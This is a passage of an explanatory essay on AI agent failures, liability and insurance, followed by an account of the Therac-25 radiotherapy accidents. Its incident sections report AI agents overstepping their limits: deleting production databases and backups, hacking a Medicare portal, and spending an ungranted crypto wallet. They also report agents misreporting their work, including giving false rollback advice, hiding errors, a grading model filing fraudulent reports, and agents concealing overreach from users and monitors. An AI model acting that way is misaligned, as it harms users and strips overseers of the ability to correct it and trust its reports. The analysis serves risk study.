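CrowdStrike had $5 billion in cash in July 2026 and could easily have paid Delta, so it did not escape these losses by being judgment proof. Deterrence can evidently fail well before a company runs out of money, because plaintiffs first have to get past contracts, laws written for other purposes and the difficulty of proving fraud. This failure was recoverable, though, because technicians could repair the computers. A failure that plainly killed people might cost a software vendor far more, as the crashes cost Boeing.

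### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability would remove some of these obstacles. Accident victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company was not careful enough. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, and many American courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed applying it to advanced AI systems and requiring developers to carry insurance.

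Deployers are already unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. According to Insure Your Agent, a website about business insurance, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

However, strict liability does not address the judgment-proof problem, and it may even give a firm that cannot pay less reason to take care than negligence would. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) notes that the two rules give such a firm different incentives. In the example above, a safeguard that halves the risk saves the firm $50 million under strict liability, because the firm stays liable for the remaining risk. Under negligence, if a court would accept the safeguard as sufficient care, installing it saves the firm the whole $100 million, because a careful firm owes nothing.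 But the firm would still deploy the agent, leaving society with an expected loss of $5 billion. The court would also have to know what counts as sufficient care for an AI agent, which is far from settled.

Compulsory insurance deals with the problem more directly. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examines rules that let people take part in a dangerous activity only if they have enough assets or liability insurance. Such rules can improve decisions about whether to take part and how much care to take. If the firm in the example had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion, so it would not deploy the agent for a $1 billion profit. But these rules can also shut out small firms whose products would have been worth having.

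Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and lowers the premium when the firm adds a safeguard. If the insurer can't tell the difference, the premium stays the same, and Shavell finds that compulsory insurance then weakens the incentive to reduce risk. An insurer could check what an agent has permission to do, or whether a person must approve its payments. Checking whether the agent is misaligned would be much harder, since even the developer often cannot tell.

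Nuclear power is the best-known precedent. In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits, and insurers would not cover the full risk. Congress responded by limiting the industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators of large reactors must now buy as much private insurance as is available and, after a serious accident at any plant, pay into a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. If damages exceeded that, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Operators therefore pay for moderate accidents but for only part of the cost of the worst ones.

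Japan did not limit nuclear operators' liability, but it required them to insure each large site for only 120 billion yen. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. The operator, Tepco, could not have paid this alone, so the government advanced money and took a controlling stake in the company. As in Shavell's model, the company's assets limited its liability in practice.

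### What insurers offer for AI agents

Nobody could currently buy anything close to $1 trillion of cover for an AI agent, and many insurers are reducing what they offer. Ordinary business policies used to cover some AI losses without mentioning AI. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers now either explicitly cover such losses or, more commonly, exclude them.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI from general liability policies. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and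 code. Most current AI agents would fit this definition because they run on language models.

Insurers are adopting these exclusions. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that she has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use the forms. The exclusions have started to appear in liability policies, according to the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance News. McMullin's firm, Lathrop GPM, says some insurers now exclude any loss that involves AI. Companies may still be covered by other policies. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) says a cyber or property policy might pay if an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupts a supply chain.

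A few insurers do sell policies specifically for AI. Insure Your Agent lists one from Armilla, which operates in the Lloyd's of London market and raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. It also lists a policy for small and medium-sized businesses from HSB, a subsidiary of the reinsurer Munich Re. Armilla's limit would be ample for most office mistakes, but it is a twentieth of what Delta says it lost and one 40,000th of the harm in the example.

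The exclusions could make some companies more careful. A company whose insurer won't cover its agent has to bear the losses itself, so a large company with a lot to lose may decide to wait. A start-up with few assets has much less reason to wait, because it couldn't pay for a disaster anyway.

### Harms too large to compensate

An insurer can be judgment proof too. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn down in any one year, and the other homeowners' premiums pay for the damage. A flaw in a popular AI model could affect a large share of its users at once, as the CrowdStrike update did, and an insurer that covered many of them would receive their claims together.

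Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for smaller failures that could easily have been catastrophes. This would make companies pay for risks that are too large to insure, while they still can. Suppose that for every failure that causes $1 trillion of harm there are a thousand minor ones of the same kind. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each minor failure would make companies pay, on average, for the catastrophe in advance. A firm worth $10 billion could afford that several times, and would probably withdraw the agent after the first such award.

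This would require courts to estimate how close a minor failure came to being a catastrophe, and the estimate could be little more than a guess. Someone would also have to notice the minor failures and bring a case. If an agent behaved well until it did something catastrophic, there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages.

Money is a poor remedy for death, and if a catastrophe killed or disempowered everyone, nobody could sue. Apart from conscience and regulation, the main deterrent to taking that risk would be developers' fear for their own lives. Developers who believed their agents were safe would have little reason to feel that fear.

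## Are the failures of today's AI agents cheap and recoverable?

Most of them probably are. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied customers' use of the company's Claude models as agents and found that only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions appeared irreversible. But a busy agent can take hundreds of actions a day, and some agents have already done things that no backup can undo.

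### How often agents do something irreversible

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do one thing, such as run a command, change a record or send a message. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service that lets other companies build Claude into their own products. It then had Claude judge, in context, how risky each call was, how independently the agent was acting and whether anyone could reverse the action.

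Claude rated 80 percent of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval for certain steps. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. The calls that seemed irreversible included ordinary actions such as sending an email to a customer.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Mistakes in software are relatively easy to catch and undo, because people can test code before they release it and can usually go back to an earlier version. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. The share of irreversible calls could therefore rise as agents spread to other fields, even if the agents get no worse.

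For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read customers' calls to check Claude's ratings, but they tested its accuracy on internal data where they could. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none but hardly ever missed it where it existed, so 73 percent is probably too high. On the other hand, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it, and many of the riskiest calls looked like security tests rather than real attacks. The figures also cover only one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026.

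Rating calls one at a time doesn't show how the irreversible ones are spread across agents. Suppose one agent edits files 500 times and another sends a single email. Only one call in 501, or 0.2 percent, is irreversible, but half of the agents have done something irreversible. This method can also miss harm that builds up over several calls that each look harmless.

Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of the irreversible share, but people are using agents more. Anthropic later reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, where programmers store code, the share of projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

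### How small rates add up

In a sample of about a million calls, 0.8 percent is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. If every action independently had the same 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the risk would grow with the number of actions in a job, as it does with repeated releases. The chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 8 percent in a job of 10 actions, 55 percent in one of 100 and 98 percent in one of 500.

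Real actions are not independent. An agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible every few minutes, while one that tidies up code may do nothing irreversible all week. In an extreme case, all the irreversible actions might occur in 2 percent of jobs and make up 40 percent of the actions in those jobs. The overall rate would still be 0.8 percent, but only about 2 percent of 100-action jobs would include an irreversible action, compared with 55 percent if actions were independent. The real share is probably between the two. Mistakes can cluster too, since an agent that has misunderstood what to tell customers may send the same wrong email to all of them.

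Irreversible actions aren't always harmful, either. Most emails to customers, for example, can't be unsent but are fine. If one irreversible action in a hundred were a mistake, an agent would make an irreversible mistake about once in 12,500 actions. Most of those mistakes might be no worse than an awkward email, and the danger is in the few that are much worse.

Some actions look reversible but are not. People can restore a deleted database if they have a good backup, but nobody can tell from the delete command alone whether one exists.

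### Deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted the live database of the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025), and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. The blogger Vanlightly remarks that Lemkin was lucky not to take its advice. Vanlightly also describes how, a few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

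Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating production databases from development databases, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit was repairing its product after release, much as Gabriel described.

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, came closer to permanent data loss in 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the founder's account. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with a single command to its cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours. At first Railway seemed unable to recover anything, but it later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. It also broadened its policy of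 waiting 48 hours before permanently erasing what customers delete.

Both companies got their data back, so these failures were recoverable. But PocketOS's backups were no use because the agent's command could reach them. The company recovered only because Railway could still retrieve the data.

A person watching the agent might not have helped PocketOS either. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is sensible when an agent goes off course gradually, but nobody can count on stopping a deletion that takes nine seconds.

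### The Medicare breach

A backup also doesn't help when an agent takes information it should not have. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened, partly from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

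OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government now plans to create an AI safety regulator.

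The breach went unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff then took almost 36 hours to see the email. If the agent had altered the health statistics instead of copying them, people might have relied on false figures for nearly three months.

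Services Australia had not chosen to use the agent, so it had no chance to decide that the defects were too serious. OpenAI had not released the agent to customers either. The harm came from training or evaluation, when developers are supposed to find such faults safely.

### What OpenAI's published cases add

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. One agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, both agents questioned whether they should do this, then went ahead. The agent with the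 wallet reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

The cases are better evidence about OpenAI's internal testing than about its products. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports in September, all of which involved unreleased models during training or evaluation, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. The misbehaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors for misalignment in all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour.

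Dividing the nineteen published cases by the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed when it found the Medicare breach would not give a failure rate, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and can publish only those it finds. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour. In the most recent case, from October, a grading model itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

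Failures that graders miss may become more common because, as in Wentworth's example of human raters, training rewards the cheating that the grader overlooks and makes it more likely next time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks this may have contributed to an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In ordinary software, a bug that users miss stays in the next version, but it doesn't get worse because they missed it.

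Other developers' agents misbehave too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, had listed 44 cases by mid-2026 in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent overstepped its task and took some steps to hide it, and in five its actions might have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs.

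Outsiders often have too little information to explain such failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) criticizes existing incident reports for relying mostly on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. OpenAI's reports describe its agents' reasoning, but a company that uses an agent it didn't build may not have such a record or want to share it.

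### How consistently agents behave

Lists of incidents can't show how often agents fail at ordinary work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

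Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. If it succeeded in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task was

(2*p* − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success because people can learn not to give the agent that task, whereas they may trust an agent that usually succeeds and be unprepared when it fails.

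Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models became much more accurate over the two years, but their overall reliability score, which combined consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models still performed well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

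The results on harm were better. The newest models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations, such as revealing someone's data, were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a few can be unacceptable in high-stakes work.

They measure safety as

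1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

where severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. This scale makes the worst violations count only four times as much as the mildest, and real costs can differ far more. Imagine two agents whose violations cost $10 if they are minor and $1 million if they are serious.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
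|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 10 percent, all minor | 1 percent, all serious |
| Safety score | 0.975 | 0.99 |
| Expected cost per task | $1 | $10,000 |

Agent B has the better score but costs ten thousand times as much. Because averages can hide rare disasters, the researchers leave safety out of the combined score and recommend treating it as a separate requirement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, where most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It also recommends measuring recoverability in any system that acts on the outside world.

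The Princeton tests cover a narrow range of work, and another AI model judged the violations. Developers have since released newer models. More importantly, the tests measure only reliability, so a misaligned agent could do well on them.

Even so, the study helps explain why unreliable agents have spread. A person who reviews the output before it takes effect, as programmers often do with coding assistants, catches many of the failures. An agent that fails unpredictably at a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable in many jobs it had to do alone.

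### What undo can repair

People can also make failures less harmful without improving the agent, by making its actions easier to reverse. The usual method is to restore an earlier copy. Replit customers, for example, can return a development database to a saved checkpoint and a production database to an earlier point in time, according to the *Data recovery* page of Replit's user documentation. On the Core plan, the history for production databases goes back seven days.

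Restoring a copy can also remove good work. If a shop restores last night's database because an agent damaged it this afternoon, it loses this morning's orders unless it has recorded them somewhere else. Someone also has to notice the damage while a good copy still exists. OpenAI took more than seven weeks to document the Medicare breach, and a seven-day history would not help with damage that took that long to discover.

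Restoring a database also doesn't bring back emails or payments already sent. People can only try to offset them, for example by sending a correction or asking for a refund. This often works between a business and its regular customers, but it works badly when the recipient is a stranger with little reason to return the money.

Delay is more promising, because it gives people time to cancel an action. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and Railway's waiting period delays deletions. A person could also approve only the irreversible actions and let the agent do everything else alone. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, the person would approve about one in 125, which is much less tedious than approving them all.

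But approval works only if someone knows in advance which actions are irreversible and the agent can't bypass it. An approval button on the official payment tool would not stop an agent that finds somebody else's wallet. This is a reason to restrict what an agent can access as well as what it may do without asking.

### Three classes of failure

The argument about "worse is better" depends most on what can still be done after a failure. Most of the incidents so far fall into the first two rows of this table.

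| What the failure does | Examples | What people can do | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages something that people have a copy of | Deleted or corrupted data, bad code | Restore it, if they notice in time and the copy survives | Yes, at Replit and PocketOS |
| Causes harm that no copy can repair | Leaked data, money sent to a stranger, injury | Limit further harm and compensate the victims | Yes for data and money; nobody was injured in the incidents above |
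| Removes people's ability to correct the agent | An agent that people can no longer stop, change or monitor | Nothing, if the loss is complete | Only small, partial versions |

Money can belong in either of the first two rows. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the required user confirmation. A shop or card company can often refund a purchase like that, but a cryptocurrency payment can normally be recovered only if the recipient agrees to send the money back.

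Agents' failures may eventually injure people. Anthropic found agents among the riskier groups of actions in its sample that appeared to be moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, retrieving patients' medical records and responding to fires. Such actions were rare, and some may have been simulated.

The third row describes the failures that worry Carlsmith and Yudkowsky, and small versions of them have already happened. The PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database, though apparently not to prevent recovery. OpenAI's grading model tried to submit false reports about an evaluation, which could have misled the people who depend on graders to find misbehaviour. But Railway could still recover the data, and OpenAI still had a record of what its model had done. An agent would have to defeat all such fallbacks together to put itself beyond correction, and nobody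 has reported one that did.

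## What did the Therac-25 accidents change in medical-device software?

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Regulators eventually made its maker add hardware protection that worked whatever the software did, and over the following decades they introduced stricter rules for medical software. It is less clear how many of those rules resulted from the Therac-25 accidents, and companies have continued to sell medical devices with dangerous software.

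Most of what is publicly known about the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which drew on lawsuits and government files. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how the maker developed its software, so they inferred much of it from letters and testimony.

### A machine that relied on its software

A medical linear accelerator destroys shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produces by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current, because a cone-shaped filter that evens out the X-rays also absorbs most of them. A beam that strong is very dangerous if it reaches a patient without passing through the target and the filter.

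On the Therac-25, this equipment sat on a turntable with three positions. For X-ray treatment, the turntable put the target and filter in the path of the beam. For electron treatment, it put magnets there that spread the beam to a safe concentration. Operators used the third position to aim the machine with a mirror and an ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. It had earlier worked with a French partner to build the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, which were older machines with a computer added for convenience. Both could work without the computer and kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start. It decided not to duplicate all the old interlocks and relied on software to check that the turntable was in the right place. The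 new machine was more compact and cheaper to produce. It went on sale in late 1982, and AECL installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada.

One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. AECL seems to have done little testing of the software separately from the machine. The company's quality assurance manager told users at a meeting that it had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

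AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 but excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure. If AECL believed them, it had little reason to worry about what an overdose would cost the company.

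### Six overdoses

Doctors at the time measured radiation doses in rads. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body would kill about half the people who received it. The Therac-25 overdoses were far larger, though they hit much smaller areas of the body.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder | Unknown |
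| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer that November | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Needed surgery; minor disability | Unknown |
| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months | Editing |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain injury; died after three weeks | Editing |
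| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer | Counter |

The doses are rough, since different clinics got very different results when they reproduced the faults.

In Hamilton the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, as usual, and the same thing happened. After the fifth shutdown the machine would not continue, and a technician who inspected it found nothing wrong. The patient said she had felt a burning, tingling shock in her hip.

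The operator was following normal procedure. Therac-25s stopped so often that one therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and almost none of these stoppages involved safety. An operator at another clinic testified that she had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

In Tyler, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

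Unlike the error codes of early Unix, the Therac-25's codes did not help operators recover from a failure. The operator's manual did not explain them, and an AECL technician later testified that the code displayed at Tyler meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The displayed dose was misleadingly low because the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the instruments measuring it. The harm to the patient was irreversible, and the people in charge did not notice it.

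### The editing fault

The fault behind both Tyler accidents was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on the timing of tasks that ran at the same time. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's account to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It went roughly as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She filled in the rest of the form and moved the cursor to the bottom line of the screen, and the program recorded that data entry was complete.
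2. One routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds were over.
4. The routine was supposed to check for changes while it waited for the magnets. But it did so only while a certain flag was on, and the program cleared that flag at the end of the first of several waits. It missed any later change.
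5. A separate routine, which controlled the turntable, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The first routine finished, found data entry marked as complete and let the treatment go ahead.

The beam was now set for X-rays, the turntable was set for electrons, and the screen showed the settings the operator wanted. The software apparently did not check the beam settings against the turntable's position.

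As part of the correction, AECL changed the program to clear the flag after setting all the magnets. AECL also added a variable to record whether the cursor was still on the bottom line, because the old one recorded only that the cursor had been there.

The fault occurred only when an operator corrected a prescription within a few seconds. Operators gained that speed with experience, so the machine became more dangerous as its users became more skilled. After the first accident at Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practiced with the operator until he could reproduce it at will. AECL still could not reproduce it the next day, until Hager explained how fast they had to type.

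### The counter fault

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. While the machine was getting ready for a treatment, the program ran a set-up test several hundred times. Leveson and Turner explain that each pass added one to a variable. The program checked the position of the turntable only when this variable was not zero.

The variable occupied a single byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 brings it back to zero:

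(255 + 1) mod 256 = 0.

The program therefore did not check the turntable on every 256th pass. At Yakima, the operator had moved the turntable to the aiming position to see where the beam would fall. He gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position, just as the variable reached zero. The full beam came on with no target in place and hit the mirror, which scattered it into the patient, who should have received 86 rads in total.

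AECL corrected this by giving the variable a fixed value other than zero on each pass instead of adding to it.

Both coding errors needed only small corrections, but Leveson and Turner think the basic mistakes were poor software engineering and building a machine that depended on its software for safety. They think almost any complex program will behave unexpectedly under some conditions. They also write that, unlike these accidents, most accidents involving software come from requirements flaws, where the program does what its designers asked for but they asked for the wrong thing or left something out.

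### Why the same error was harmless on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, physicists who used the older Therac-20 wondered whether it had the same problem. Frank Borger, at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that whenever a new class of students started using his machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the failures stopped for months. He found that the students edited the settings in odd ways, and certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same editing bug as in the Therac-25, which had reused some of the Therac-20's routines.

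The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and kept it from turning on in this state, so the same error that killed two people in Tyler was only a nuisance to its users in Chicago.

For anyone applying Gabriel's thesis, the most useful fact in the case is probably that the harm a software fault does depends on what surrounds the software. On the Therac-20, the program was "basically good" in something like Gabriel's sense, since it did its job and people could put up with its failures. But the interlocks also hid the error. Nobody had much reason to look for a deadly bug when a fuse blew, and years of apparently safe use made the software look fit for a machine with fewer interlocks. In *The Therac-25*, a review of progress since the accidents, Leveson (2017) reports that engineers still make this mistake and that some government standards treat reused software as safer.

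### From denial to hardware protection

AECL had its first warning within weeks. Tim Still, the physicist at the hospital in Marietta, called to ask whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers called back and told him it could not. The patient filed a lawsuit that autumn, but AECL still did not investigate.

AECL investigated the Hamilton accident, but its engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position and redesigned that part of the system. AECL then announced that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, but its report to the FDA said it could not be sure of the cause. It also wrote to four American users, asking them to check part of the machine by eye before each treatment, without mentioning that anyone had been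 hurt.

A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a device that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for the same device and also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end a treatment. AECL did not install the device. It still let operators press "P" to resume treatment after a malfunction, but reduced the limit from five times to three.

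The announcement about improved safety did harm at Yakima. When the first patient there developed a striped burn, the staff wrote to AECL, which replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff considered whether a heating pad had caused the burn, but they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes. They recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later explained that after such a large improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault.

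AECL also told the Tyler hospital that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into use on April 7, 1986, and four days later it fatally injured the second patient.

AECL then reported the accidents to the FDA and wrote to its customers, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix its contacts open with electrical tape as a temporary remedy. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. On May 2 the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it.

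Hospitals using the machine also formed a group to share information, and several had already added their own safety devices. AECL called one of these, an interlock at the Vancouver clinic, redundant. The users disagreed and complained that AECL was not telling them enough. Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and led the effort to fix them, while the manufacturer was slow to respond.

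The repair plan took more than a year. AECL submitted the first version in June 1986. The FDA asked for a documented test plan, and AECL replied that no single plan existed because it had tested the hardware and software over many years. AECL revised the repair plan in November and again in December. When the second Yakima accident happened in January 1987, the FDA was still reviewing the plan and AECL had not installed the changes. An AECL manager said afterwards that those changes would have prevented the accident.

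On February 10, 1987, 20 months after the first overdose, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. Canada did the same. Leveson and Turner quote an internal memorandum from that month in which an FDA director wrote that correcting the known faults was not enough, because it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the software could fail and, judging by past experience, there could well be other faults that would cause serious injury. The FDA already knew of two more features that could accidentally expose patients to radiation. One was that some keys an operator might use to edit a prescription could start the beam.

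The FDA insisted on protection that did not depend on finding the remaining faults. The fifth and final revision of the plan, in July 1987, included a circuit, independent of the software, that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. It also included the turntable sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. Hardware would prevent the beam from coming on with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL also made more than 20 software changes.

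Late in the review, the FDA still had little reason to trust the software alone. AECL sent it test results that appeared to show that the editing fix did not work, because a technician had filled in the form wrongly and nobody at the company had noticed. An outside consultant then inspected the most dangerous parts of the code and found no path that would make them fail. However, the routines that spread the beam and selected its energy were too complex for the consultant to assess with high confidence in the time available. AECL added interlocks for both functions. The refitted machines went back into use, and nobody reported another accident with them.

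### Clearance by similarity

The FDA had never examined whether the Therac-25 was safe in its own right, because AECL only had to show that it was "substantially equivalent" to machines already on the market. This route, called 510(k), is open to many devices and is much less demanding than premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. According to *FDA*, a page on the teaching website Computing Cases, about 94 percent of devices took the 510(k) route in 1984.

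The route saves a lot of time when a new device really is much like an old one, but the Therac-25 shows how it can go wrong. The machine treated the same diseases with the same kinds of beam as its predecessors, but it relied on software for much of the protection that their hardware had provided. A reviewer who compared what the machines did for patients could easily have missed this change.

Congress later defined equivalence in the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990*. The new device must have the same intended use as the old one. If a significant design feature differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, and the difference must not raise new safety questions. A company that replaced interlocks with software would have found this test harder to pass, if it had told the FDA about the change and the FDA had recognised it as significant.

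### The rules that followed

When the accidents began, American hospitals were not required to report them to anyone. Manufacturers had been required to since December 1984, but they could report only what they knew about and were willing to admit. According to *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the FDA could request a recall but had to go to court to order one. That is why the FDA's letter of February 1987 was a request.

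The main measures since then are:

| Date | Measure | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Safe Medical Devices Act | Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device; the FDA gains the power to order a halt to its use and then a recall |
| 1991 | FDA guidance for reviewers of computer-controlled devices | Manufacturers seeking 510(k) clearance should document how they developed and tested the software, in more detail where a failure could do more harm |
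| 1996, in force from 1997 | Design controls, part of the FDA's Quality System Regulation | Manufacturers must set out what a design has to do, review and test it against that, validate the software and control later changes |
| 2006, amended 2015 | IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software | Manufacturers assign software to a safety class that decides how rigorous their development process must be |
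| 2023 | Revised FDA guidance on software in premarket submissions | Manufacturers should supply basic or enhanced documentation, depending on the risk |
| February 2026 | Quality Management System Regulation | Replaces most of the 1996 text with the international standard ISO 13485, which has its own design controls |

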